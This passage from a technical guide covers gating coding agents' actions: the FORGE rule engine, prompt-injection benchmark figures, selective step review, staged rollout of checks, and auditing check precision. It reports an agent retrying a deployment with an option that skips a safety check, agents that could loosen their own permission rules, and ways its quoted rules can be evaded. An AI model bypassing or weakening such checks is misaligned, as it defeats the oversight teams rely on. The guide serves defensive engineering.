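4. blocks the action if any rule denies it, and otherwise runs it if a rule allows it
5. applies the team's default if no rule does either

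When FORGE blocks an agent, it gives the agent the reason and a suggestion. It bases its verdict on the rules, never on the agent's own account of what it did, although a team can write a rule that uses a model to evaluate text. FORGE can guarantee that a forbidden action won't run, but only if every relevant action passes through it and the recorded facts are correct.

### A push that has to wait for a scan

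Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated FORGE on a task almost identical to the bookshop's. Copilot, in the VS Code editor, had to add a search endpoint to a small web service. FORGE blocked it from pushing code until a secret scan and a security scan had covered every edit. Edits to the dependency list also needed a vulnerability scan.

The agent wrote a query that pasted the user's text into the database command. Its tests passed because none of them included an attack. When the agent tried to push, FORGE blocked the push because no security scan had covered one of the edits, and returned an instruction to run the scanner. The scanner reported the flaw. The agent rewrote the query so the database would treat the user's text only as data, and the next security scan and the scan for secrets both passed. FORGE then allowed the push.

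The rule for the security scan works roughly like this:

```
covered(E)   :- edit(E), passed_scan(S), depends_on(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- edit(E), not covered(E).
deny(A)      :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

A scan covers an edit only if it depends on that edit. If the agent had scanned the project before writing the query, the scan would have passed, but it could not have depended on the later edit, so FORGE would have refused the push. The refusal would have been correct because the scanner had not checked the new query. The repair is also an edit, so it needs a passing scan. The final scan came after both edits and covered both.

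This demonstration covered only one task and did not measure how often the gate catches flaws or wrongly blocks pushes. The gate will also let through any flaw that the scanner misses.

The published rules also leave some gaps that a team should close before using them:

- The rule recognises a push by the text `git push`, but `git -C bookshop push` does the same thing without containing that text.
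- It counts a scan as passed if the output contains `PASS`. A failed report that quotes a setting called `DB_PASSWORD` would also match, unless the scanning tool leaves such text out.
- It checks that the scan came after the edit, but not that the scan read the edited file. The scanning tool should therefore always cover the whole project.

The last gap comes from how FORGE builds its graph. When it is unclear whether one event influenced another, FORGE adds an arrow. Here, that makes FORGE block less, because an extra arrow from an edit to a scan makes an unscanned edit count as scanned. Palumbo and colleagues consider adding arrows the cautious choice because an extra arrow can make FORGE block more, which is true of the email rule.

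### A limit on unscanned edits

With only the push rule, an agent could write thousands of lines before its first scan. If that scan found an unsafe query in the early code, the agent might have to rework much of what it had built on it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a second rule. FORGE blocks further edits once the agent has made more than 1,000 lines of changes that no passing security scan has covered.

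This moves the scan earlier, but every edit still needs a passing scan before it can be pushed. The 1,000-line limit was a guess that suited the demonstration and would need adjusting for a larger project.

As published, the rule could also stop the agent from fixing flaws. Suppose the agent has changed 1,100 lines and the scan finds a flaw. The agent has to edit the code to fix it, but FORGE blocks all edits until a scan passes. The team could avoid this by counting only the lines changed since the last completed scan, whether it passed or failed. The push rule would still require a passing scan.

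### What FORGE costs

Palumbo and colleagues did not measure the overhead of the coding rules, but they measured FORGE on other tasks. The most detailed figures come from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. The agent used GPT-4o, and in every case the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Additional protection | Successful attacks (percent) | Ordinary tasks completed (percent) | Mean runtime (seconds) |
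|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 | 5.93 |
| A model chooses the allowed tools in advance | 3.1 | 73.4 | 6.40 |
| FORGE, checking where each argument came from | 0.9 | 62.5 | 7.70 |
| FORGE, blocking most actions after untrusted input | 0.6 | 33.2 | 10.18 |

FORGE reduced the attack success rate to below 1 percent under both sets of rules. Most of the remaining "successes" were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted. Others needed no tool call, as when the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer.

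The drop in completed ordinary tasks is a bigger problem than the added time. With the more permissive FORGE rules, the agent completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks than with no added protection. It completed only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which FORGE blocked something. Mean runtime rose by 30 percent but the median rose by only about 6 percent, so a minority of slow runs must account for most of the increase.

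The rules contribute much more to these drawbacks than the software that evaluates them. On the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, FORGE typically returned a decision in less than a millisecond. Average runtime rose by less than 7 percent and average model costs by less than 4 percent. The average success rate across three leading models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

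FORGE also did well in two smaller tests. An agent that had only a written instruction against leaking data sent confidential merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, while FORGE prevented the leak every time. In a multi-agent system for drug safety research, FORGE blocked 40 unapproved database requests over 15 runs, and all 15 answers were still correct.

A coding team might lose less work than the agents on AgentDojo did, because an agent can usually satisfy the push rule by running a scan. But if the scanner raises a false alarm, the agent may be stuck until someone reviews it. The agent might also break working code to clear the alert, as the models did on BaxBench.

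### Checking only some steps

FORGE can check every action because it reaches verdicts quickly. Having a model review every step is much slower and more expensive. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could review only the steps that seem to need it.

In their system, a small model scores each action that the coding agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the action runs. If it is low, the coding agent suggests alternatives and the small model chooses among them. They ran this on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with two coding models:

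| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved (percent) / relative cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved (percent) / relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 75.47 / 1.00 | 72.60 / 1.00 |
| Compare alternatives at every step, judged by the coding model | 75.27 / 3.35 | 72.67 / 3.99 |
| Compare alternatives at every step, judged by a small untrained model | 76.40 / 2.26 | 72.53 / 2.03 |
| Make three full attempts and choose one | 75.85 / 3.50 | 74.30 / 4.19 |
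| Compare alternatives only at selected steps | 77.20 / 1.09 | 74.27 / 1.13 |

The selective method compared alternatives at fewer than 4 percent of steps, or one or two steps in a typical run. It cost much less than reviewing every step. Its gain of 1.73 percentage points over no review is less certain, because that is about nine problems out of 500 and results varied by around a point between runs. The researchers chose MiniMax's score threshold using some of the same problems, and treated the small model as free to run.

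An earlier trial compared ways of choosing which steps to review. The agent solved 76.6 percent of problems with review of only the last steps, and 75 percent with review of every fifth step. The trial tested each method only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Telling the agent in advance to offer varied alternatives lowered the success rate more, to about 70 percent.

Selective review makes sense for improving an agent's work, because a missed improvement is rarely serious. It is a poor way to enforce an absolute rule, because the forbidden action could be among the 96 percent of steps that don't get a closer look.

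The bookshop can combine the two approaches. A linter can run after every edit, and a quick program can check each new package before installation. The security scan can wait until the agent has finished a group of edits. The push gate then checks that every edit has been scanned.

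## Introducing the checks and keeping the merge gate

The bookshop's team now has several checks to add, but it doesn't yet know how often each one will block something it shouldn't. If they all start blocking on the same day and the agent stalls, the developers will probably switch everything off. A safer order is:

1. Run each check without letting it block anything, and record its verdicts.
2. Have a person review a sample of the calls it would have blocked.
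3. Turn on blocking for the rules whose verdicts were nearly always right.
4. Fix the remaining rules and turn on blocking for them one at a time.

The team needs some protection against irreversible actions from the first day, because logging a deletion doesn't restore the deleted catalogue. Until the database rule is ready to block deletions, the team can remove the delete permission from the agent's account.

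### Recording verdicts first

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this arrangement for agents whose tool calls pass through its gateway. The team marks each policy as active or log-only. The gateway evaluates both kinds on the same live calls, but only active policies can block them. AWS counts how often a log-only policy matches a call and how often it would have changed the decision.

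AWS treats a count of changed verdicts that stays at zero as the main sign that a policy is ready to enforce, because enforcing it would not block any current traffic. But a policy with a count of zero also isn't preventing anything yet. If the count is above zero, someone has to read the calls to find out whether blocking them would have been correct.

For a check that returns a score, AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks, labelling samples from the top, middle and bottom of the range, and then choosing the threshold.

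The team can't tell from a log how the agent would have responded to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. It might have found an allowed alternative, repeated the call or given up. The team can learn which only after blocking begins.

### Microsoft's four-week schedule

Microsoft's *Pre-Commit Hook Rollout Template* gives a schedule for introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit's hooks, which run when someone commits code. A team could introduce tool-call gates in the same way.

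| Week | What the hooks block |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, they only warn |
| 2 | Invalid policy files |
| 3 | Everything they check, including passwords and unfinished code |
| 4 | The same, after the team removes the option to go back to warnings |

This advice comes from the vendor, Microsoft, which gives no results from teams that followed it. The *Advisory-to-Blocking Graduation Checklist* adds conditions for switching from warnings to blocking. The project should have run for at least two weeks without a false alarm that would have stopped legitimate work. Every custom rule needs test cases, and the team needs a written procedure for going back to warnings. After the switch, the team watches the refusal rate for 48 hours and reviews the results after 30 days. Microsoft warns that a high refusal rate may only mean that some allow rules are missing.

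The number of calls matters more than the number of weeks. If a check has judged 100 allowed calls without a false alarm, its true false-block rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or six false blocks in a session of 200 calls. After 1,000 allowed calls without a false alarm, the plausible maximum rate is about 0.3 percent. A busy agent can make 1,000 calls in a day, but they should come from varied tasks, because calls within one session tend to be alike.

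### Mistakes in the policy files

A policy file is also code, and a mistake in it can be hard to notice. In a Microsoft blog post, *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents*, mosiddi (2026) gives the example of a typo that silently disables every deny rule. The agent then runs unprotected until someone notices, which could take a long time because its work continues normally.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a similar risk. Claude Code skips a malformed permission rule in a user's or project's settings, and skips the whole file if it isn't valid JSON. An interactive session starts with a warning, but a non-interactive run shows no dialog and continues with the remaining settings, so an overnight job could run without its deny rules.

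Settings that a company deploys to its developers' machines get stricter treatment. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, Claude Code refuses to start if the settings file isn't valid JSON. If it can't read the file's list of denied actions, it also ignores the file's list of allowed actions. But if the operating system denies access to the file and no other company policy is available, sessions start without the file's rules.

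A team can look for mistakes in three ways. A validator checks the file's structure before each commit, and Microsoft's strict mode also looks for conflicting rules. AWS uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive or too restrictive. Neither method can tell whether a rule covers the commands its author had in mind, so the rule also needs examples. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a format in which each rule for Codex can include its own:

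```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["dropdb", "catalogue"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["dropdb catalogue", "dropdb --if-exists catalogue"],
)
```

The `dropdb` command deletes a database. Codex compares the pattern with the start of a command, so this rule misses the second example, where an option comes before the database name. Codex checks the examples when it loads the file, which exposes the mistake before the agent runs anything.

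The team should also confirm that the agent has loaded the rules. In Claude Code, `/status` lists the settings files in use and `claude doctor` lists the entries it rejected. A scheduled job can also submit a harmless call that the rules forbid and alert the team if the call goes through.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit these files. Claude Code applies most changes to permissions and hooks during the session, so an agent with write access to the project's settings could loosen its own rules during a task. Pull request review would come too late to prevent that.

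### Four stages before runtime

Microsoft sorts its other checks into four stages. The last is "runtime", when a finished agent acts on a company's systems, because the toolkit is mainly for teams that build and release agents. A coding agent makes its tool calls before the commit, so the bookshop's tool-call gates run before all four stages.

| Stage | What the checks catch |
|---|---|
| Commit | Malformed policy files, passwords, unfinished code, and cryptography outside approved modules |
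| Pull request | Vulnerable or unpinned dependencies, disallowed licences, passwords anywhere in the project's history, and missing sign-offs |
| Build | Failed compliance checks, unsafe build scripts, flaws in the compiled program, and internal packages that share a name with a public one |
| Release | Unsigned files, an incomplete list of components, and missing records of where and how the software was built |

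Some checks run at several stages. Microsoft scans for passwords at the commit, the pull request and the build, because developers can avoid commit hooks by editing files on GitHub's website or never installing the hooks. A later scan catches a password that got past the hook, but by then it has left the developer's machine and the team should replace it.

Many build checks run only when certain files change. Microsoft therefore adds a final job, `ci-complete`, which blocks the merge if any other job failed. Microsoft's *Shift-Left Governance* says this job accepts skipped checks. If someone sets a file filter wrongly, a scan could stop running without blocking the merge.

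The sign-off check confirms that the pull request contains completed checklists for security, privacy and other reviews, but it can't verify that anyone did the reviews. An agent that writes its own pull request could fill in the checklists itself.

### What to leave at the merge gate

Some checks belong at the merge because the change is complete by then. A reviewer can judge whether 30 edits, each allowed separately, add up to the search feature the developer wanted. It is also reasonable to run a half-hour test suite once per change, but not after every edit.

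The merge gate is also the first place where different agents' changes are combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents working on the same pricing service. One adds a price cache to save database lookups and makes the existing update function clear it. The other adds a bulk update that writes directly to the database. Both changes work alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the cached price of 100.

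It isn't clear how often this happens. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes to Django, a web framework, and found only one such failure in 834 runs. In tasks they built to provoke the problem, 105 of 108 runs failed. They warn that neither result measures everyday work, since the Django changes had already been through human review and the built tasks were designed to cause failures. On the built tasks, a short, accurate message about the other agent's change prevented the failure in 82 percent of runs.

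Agents often work in parallel. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 79.4 percent were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project. They also tried merging one pair from each of several hundred projects. Git reported a conflict in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same brand of agent and 41.7 percent of pairs from different brands. These conflict rates leave out changes that merge cleanly but fail to build or behave wrongly.

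The merge gate should therefore build and test each change together with the latest shared code, and repeat this if another change merges first. It should also flag edits to existing tests for review. Xia and colleagues discarded agents' edits to test files because those edits could interfere with the tests used for grading.

Conflicts found at the merge can still be hard to fix. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested agents on tasks with contradictory changes. With open-weight models, the success rate was 9 percent with an ordinary Git merge and 19 percent when a model reconciled the changes. The best parallel arrangement reached 28 percent, compared with 60 percent when one agent handed its work to another. Tasks that depend on each other are probably better done in sequence.

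The merge gate should also repeat the early checks on a system that the agent doesn't control. GitLab (2026) points out that a security plugin inside Claude Code reviews what Claude writes and commits, but misses commits that a developer makes from a separate terminal. Teams can configure GitLab's scans from outside the project, so an edit to the project can't remove them. GitLab's approval rules prevent an agent, or the developer who prompted it, from approving the agent's change.

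Some problems can't be found even at the merge. A dependency can pass every scan and turn out to be vulnerable a year later, so the team has to keep scanning code it has already released.

### The merge request as the main enforcement point

GitLab, which sells a platform for managing code and running these gates, argues in *Prepare your pipeline for AI-discovered zero-days* (2026) for enforcing security policy at the merge request, its name for a pull request. A company would define its policies once, apply them to every project, and record who approved each exception. Simple problems such as passwords in code would be flagged in the editor, leaving reviewers more time for risks that involve several parts of the system.

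The merge request is a good place to enforce rules because every change has to pass through it, whether a person or an agent wrote it and whichever tools they used. Earlier checks are easier to avoid. But CNCF argues that relying on a single gate creates a bottleneck and leaves all the repairs until the last moment.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the team separates rules about code from rules about actions. For rules about code, such as a ban on unsafe queries, the merge gate can be the only check that can block a change, and earlier scans can be there to save time. Rules about actions, such as deleting a table or installing a package, still need a gate before the tool call.

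GitLab has since moved in this direction. Its *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends approval rules for merges as well as setting each of an agent's tools to run freely, require approval or stay blocked.

### How to audit a check

A check can have low error rates and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 0.5 percent of them break a rule. A check catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other calls:

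| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that break the rule | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Calls that follow the rule | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |

The check's precision is 45 out of about 145, or 31 percent, so more than two-thirds of its blocks are mistakes. With p, r and f as in the earlier cost rule (the violation, catch and false-block rates):

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

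Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change to the example | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 31 |
| The check catches every violation | 50 | 100 | 33 |
| It wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of allowed calls | 45 | 10 | 82 |
| 5 percent of calls break the rule | 450 | 95 | 83 |
| 0.05 percent of calls break the rule | 4.5 | 100 | 4 |

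Reducing false blocks greatly improves the check's precision, while catching more violations barely helps. Precision falls when the agent gets better at following the rule, even if the check stays the same, so a team that upgrades its model should measure precision again.

Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4 percent and a miss rate of 17 percent for Claude Code's auto mode. By the same calculation, about half of its blocks would be correct if 0.5 percent of calls were dangerous, and about 2 percent would be correct if only one call in 10,000 were dangerous. These are rough estimates because the two error rates come from different sets of calls.

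A check with low precision can still be worth using. By the cost rule, 31 percent precision could be acceptable for a gate that protects the live database, but it would be hard to defend for a formatting rule. A gate that is right only 5 percent of the time, like the airline's baggage gate, needs a very strong justification.

A reviewer can measure precision by reading all 145 blocked calls. They should compare each one with the written rule, not with the check's code.

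Missed violations are much harder to find. Only 5 of the 9,855 allowed calls broke the rule, so a random sample of 200 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. Submitting known violations as tests and tracing later problems back to the calls that caused them works better. Anthropic collected its real cases this way, from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, but this method leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

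### Signs that a check is failing

When an agent keeps retrying after a refusal, often the refusal message doesn't explain what to do or the block was a mistake. The agent may also be looking for a way around the check. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. The log of the checks should record what the agent did after each refusal, because a count of blocked calls alone would make this case look like a success.

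Abandoned tasks are another warning sign. The team can compare the current completion rate with the rate for similar tasks when the check was only recording. Overnight jobs need particular attention because a non-interactive Claude Code run ends after too many refusals instead of asking the developer.

A growing list of exceptions can gradually disable a check. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules letting shell commands run without asking, and the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5 percent of users allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they still apply in the other modes. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date. If the same exception keeps coming up, the team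 should probably change the rule behind the check.

If a rule never fires, the agent may never break it, or the rule may have a typo, a wrong path or a pattern that matches nothing. The quickest way to find out is to submit a call that it forbids. Microsoft also recommends alerts for gaps in the log, which could mean that calls are bypassing the check.

The last sign is that the merge gate finds as many defects as before. The team should count defects per merged change, because agents may be producing more changes, and should keep the merge checks unchanged during the comparison. If unsafe queries still reach the gate at the same rate, the early scan may be missing them, or the agent may be silencing alerts without fixing the code. GitLab also suggests tracking how often the team reverts AI-assisted changes. Introducing a check in half of the projects first makes it easier to separate its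 effect from that of a new model.

When a check shows these signs, the team can switch it back to recording without blocking while someone repairs it. AWS lets the team do this for a single policy without deleting the policy, so they can test the repaired version on live calls before it blocks anything again.
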